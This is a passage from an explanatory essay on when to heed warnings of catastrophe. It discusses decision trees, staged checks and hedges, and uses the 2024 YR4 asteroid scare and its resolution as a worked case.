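Someone using a stricter tree would ask the third question even when experts are worried, and would heed only warnings of irreversible loss. Whether they heeded the warning about Apophis would depend on whose loss they counted. An impact could have devastated a region, and the people living there could never have recovered what they lost, but humanity as a whole would have recovered.

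The third question, about irreversibility, also differs from the other two. A mechanism and expert support are evidence that a warning is true, whereas irreversibility makes a miss worse without making the warning more likely. Including it lets a warning pass on less evidence when more is at stake, as the action threshold requires. However, it also lets Pascal's mugger pass if he describes a machine for killing people, because the machine is a mechanism and the deaths would be irreversible. Requiring expert support in every case would stop him, but it would also stop any true warning that experts had been slow to accept.

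These questions are an illustration, and nobody has tested them on a fair sample of past warnings. They would also become less useful once people knew about them. Almost anyone can think up a mechanism, and a campaign can usually find a few sympathetic professors and describe its danger as irreversible. In the table, a false warning gets a "yes" to each question 20% of the time. If campaigners learned to raise that to 60%, the strictest tree would produce 216 false alarms per 1,000 warnings instead of eight. Expert support is probably the hardest to fake, provided "independent" means that the experts reached their views separately and gain nothing from the alarm.

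### Checking first and spending later

A tree has only two outcomes, dismiss or heed, so it counts both searching an archive and evacuating a country as heeding. A staged response divides heeding into steps. It starts with a check that takes few resources. If the check doesn't rule out the danger, the next step is a hedge, a modest measure that reduces the harm or keeps a larger response possible. The full response follows only if the danger still looks real.

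Screening can cost less than dismissing every warning even when the test isn't free. In the example of the 1,000 warnings, screening with a free test cost less than dismissing them all if a miss cost more than about 63 times as much as a response. If testing each warning costs a fiftieth as much as a response, that threshold rises only to about 88 times.

Staging also makes better and more expensive checks practical. Suppose a second test costs 0.5 per warning and passes 90% of true warnings and 10% of false ones. Giving it to all 1,000 warnings would cost 500. Giving it only to the 51 or so that pass the first test costs about 25 and cuts the expected number of false alarms from 50 to five. But the second test also rejects some true warnings, so the overall detection rate falls from 80% to 72%. If a miss costs more than about 246 times as much as a response, skipping the second test and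 responding to everything that passed the first has a lower expected cost.

Hedges are most valuable when people expect to know more later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in 1974 with the example of a natural area. An owner who preserves the area can still develop it later, but she can't undo development if she then learns how valuable the area was. Arrow and Fisher concluded that even someone who cares only about the average result should count this lost choice against developing now.

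The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose one has a 10% chance of being true and the catastrophe would cost 100. Doing nothing costs 10 on average, and a full response costs 8. Now suppose a hedge that costs 1 would keep the full response possible for another year, by which time everyone will know whether the warning is true. Someone who buys the hedge pays 1 for certain and another 8 only one time in ten, for an average of 1.8. The hedge would be worth buying at any price below 7.2. But if nobody would learn anything during the year, she would face the same choice at the end and would have bought the hedge for nothing.

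Irreversible losses are a reason for precaution, but some responses are irreversible too, which is a reason to delay them. If the queen abandons her island for good and a neighbour moves in, she can't return if the volcano turns out to be quiet. Getting the boats ready leaves her free to go or stay. American officials could have kept their options open in the same way in 1976 by making the swine flu vaccine and waiting to use it.

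### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers who track asteroids already work in stages, rating each danger on the Torino scale, which combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* explains that the scale runs from 0 (no chance of an impact) to 10 (a certain impact that would probably devastate the whole planet). Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, found that only Apophis and 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, had reached level 3 or higher in the past 25 years.

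A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth on its return on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Estimated chance of hitting the Earth | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | Small telescopes confirmed the discovery as a matter of routine |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | Astronomers formally notified the United Nations |
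| 5 February | 1.6% | Space agencies discussed missions but recommended none |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The world's largest telescopes were tracking the asteroid |
| 24 February | 0.004% | Astronomers withdrew the warning |

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a notice when the chance of an asteroid impact passes 1%. Its first notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave a strip of possible impact sites that included parts of South America and Africa. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) considers a case when the chance is above 1% and the asteroid is more than 50 metres across. SMPAG met on 31 January and decided it was too early to act. Five days later it still thought it was too early to recommend a mission, and planned to review the case by early May at the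 latest.

At a meeting in early February, IAWN (2025) decided to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1%. Setting such thresholds in advance makes it harder to overreact to a frightening headline or to keep studying a danger long after it calls for action.

The check consisted of measuring the asteroid's position. As the asteroid moved away and faded, the work passed from small telescopes to ones about two metres across, and then to much larger ones such as the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Micheli and colleagues counted 504 observations from 63 stations in less than six months. The last sighting from the ground took 50 minutes of exposures on the Very Large Telescope. The check mainly used telescope time that astronomers could have spent on other research, along with the work of the people who coordinated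 it, some of it over the holidays. A full response could have meant evacuating the strip, knocking the asteroid off course or blowing it up, as the journalist Billings described in *Scientific American*, but none of these was needed.

The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose for seven weeks and then collapsed. Improving measurements can produce this pattern, though it may look like confusion among the astronomers. The European Space Agency's statement *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains that the chance rose because a growing share of the asteroid's remaining possible orbits led to an impact. For example, if the asteroid's possible positions on the possible impact date form a line 100 Earths long that includes the Earth, and every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to 32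 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. If more measurements shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to almost nothing.

An asteroid that was going to hit would have produced the same early rise, so in mid-February nobody could tell whether this one would. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3% chance of impact will miss. Someone who judged the astronomers by accuracy would count nearly all of these warnings as false alarms, but each false alarm takes some telescope time and ends with a clear answer.

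Further measurements with the James Webb Space Telescope left a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would strike the Moon in 2032 and throw up debris that could damage satellites. NASA (2026) ruled that out too in March 2026, after Webb had found the asteroid again in February. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) also reports no possible impact with the Earth in the next 100 years.

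### Where staging fails

The scare about the Moon nearly showed what happens when a check takes too long. After the spring of 2025, the asteroid was too faint for ground telescopes to see until 2028, when it would have been too late to prepare a mission to redirect it. *2024 YR4* (2026) reports a search through old images for an earlier sighting, which was partly an attempt to avoid that wait. Barbee (2025) studied possible missions and found that the best launch dates for a scouting spacecraft were in late 2028, about three years away at the time. Deflecting the asteroid already looked impractical. Anyone who wanted to send the scout would have had to start building it before knowing whether it was needed.

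Webb's observations avoided that choice by giving the answer two years sooner than ground telescopes could have. Other asteroids may not get the same attention. Borzych expects two new observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now, and de Wit and colleagues warn that many of the small ones will fade before anyone can measure their orbits well enough. One remedy is to prepare for such asteroids as a class instead of waiting for a particular one to pose a threat. A 2022 survey of priorities in planetary science, quoted in *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), recommended practising a rapid flyby of an asteroid 50 to 100 metres across.

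Waiting for the answer is no use if it will arrive too late for a full response to work. In the example with the 10% warning, the person must again choose between paying 8 now and losing 10 on average, so she should pay. Petrov had the same problem on a scale of minutes. Ground radar could have confirmed a missile attack, but only when the missiles were nearly there.

Staging also fails when a small measure achieves nothing. Getting the boats ready helps the queen because some people can escape in them at short notice. But half a sea wall may hold back no water, and a push too weak to make an asteroid miss the Earth could move the impact from one country to another. A hedge that neither reduces the harm nor makes the full response easier later only adds expense, which leaves a choice between doing nothing and carrying out the full response.

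The hardest cases are warnings that only the catastrophe itself could confirm. Before they switched on their collider, the physicists at Brookhaven could study cosmic rays and the Moon, which was a useful and inexpensive check. But they couldn't run the machine gently for a year and watch for early signs of a dangerous strangelet, because the first sign would have been the destruction of the Earth. Once people in that position have used up the indirect evidence, they have to compare their best estimate of the danger with the action threshold for the full response. If they insist on proof before they act, they will do the same thing as someone following the dismissal rule.
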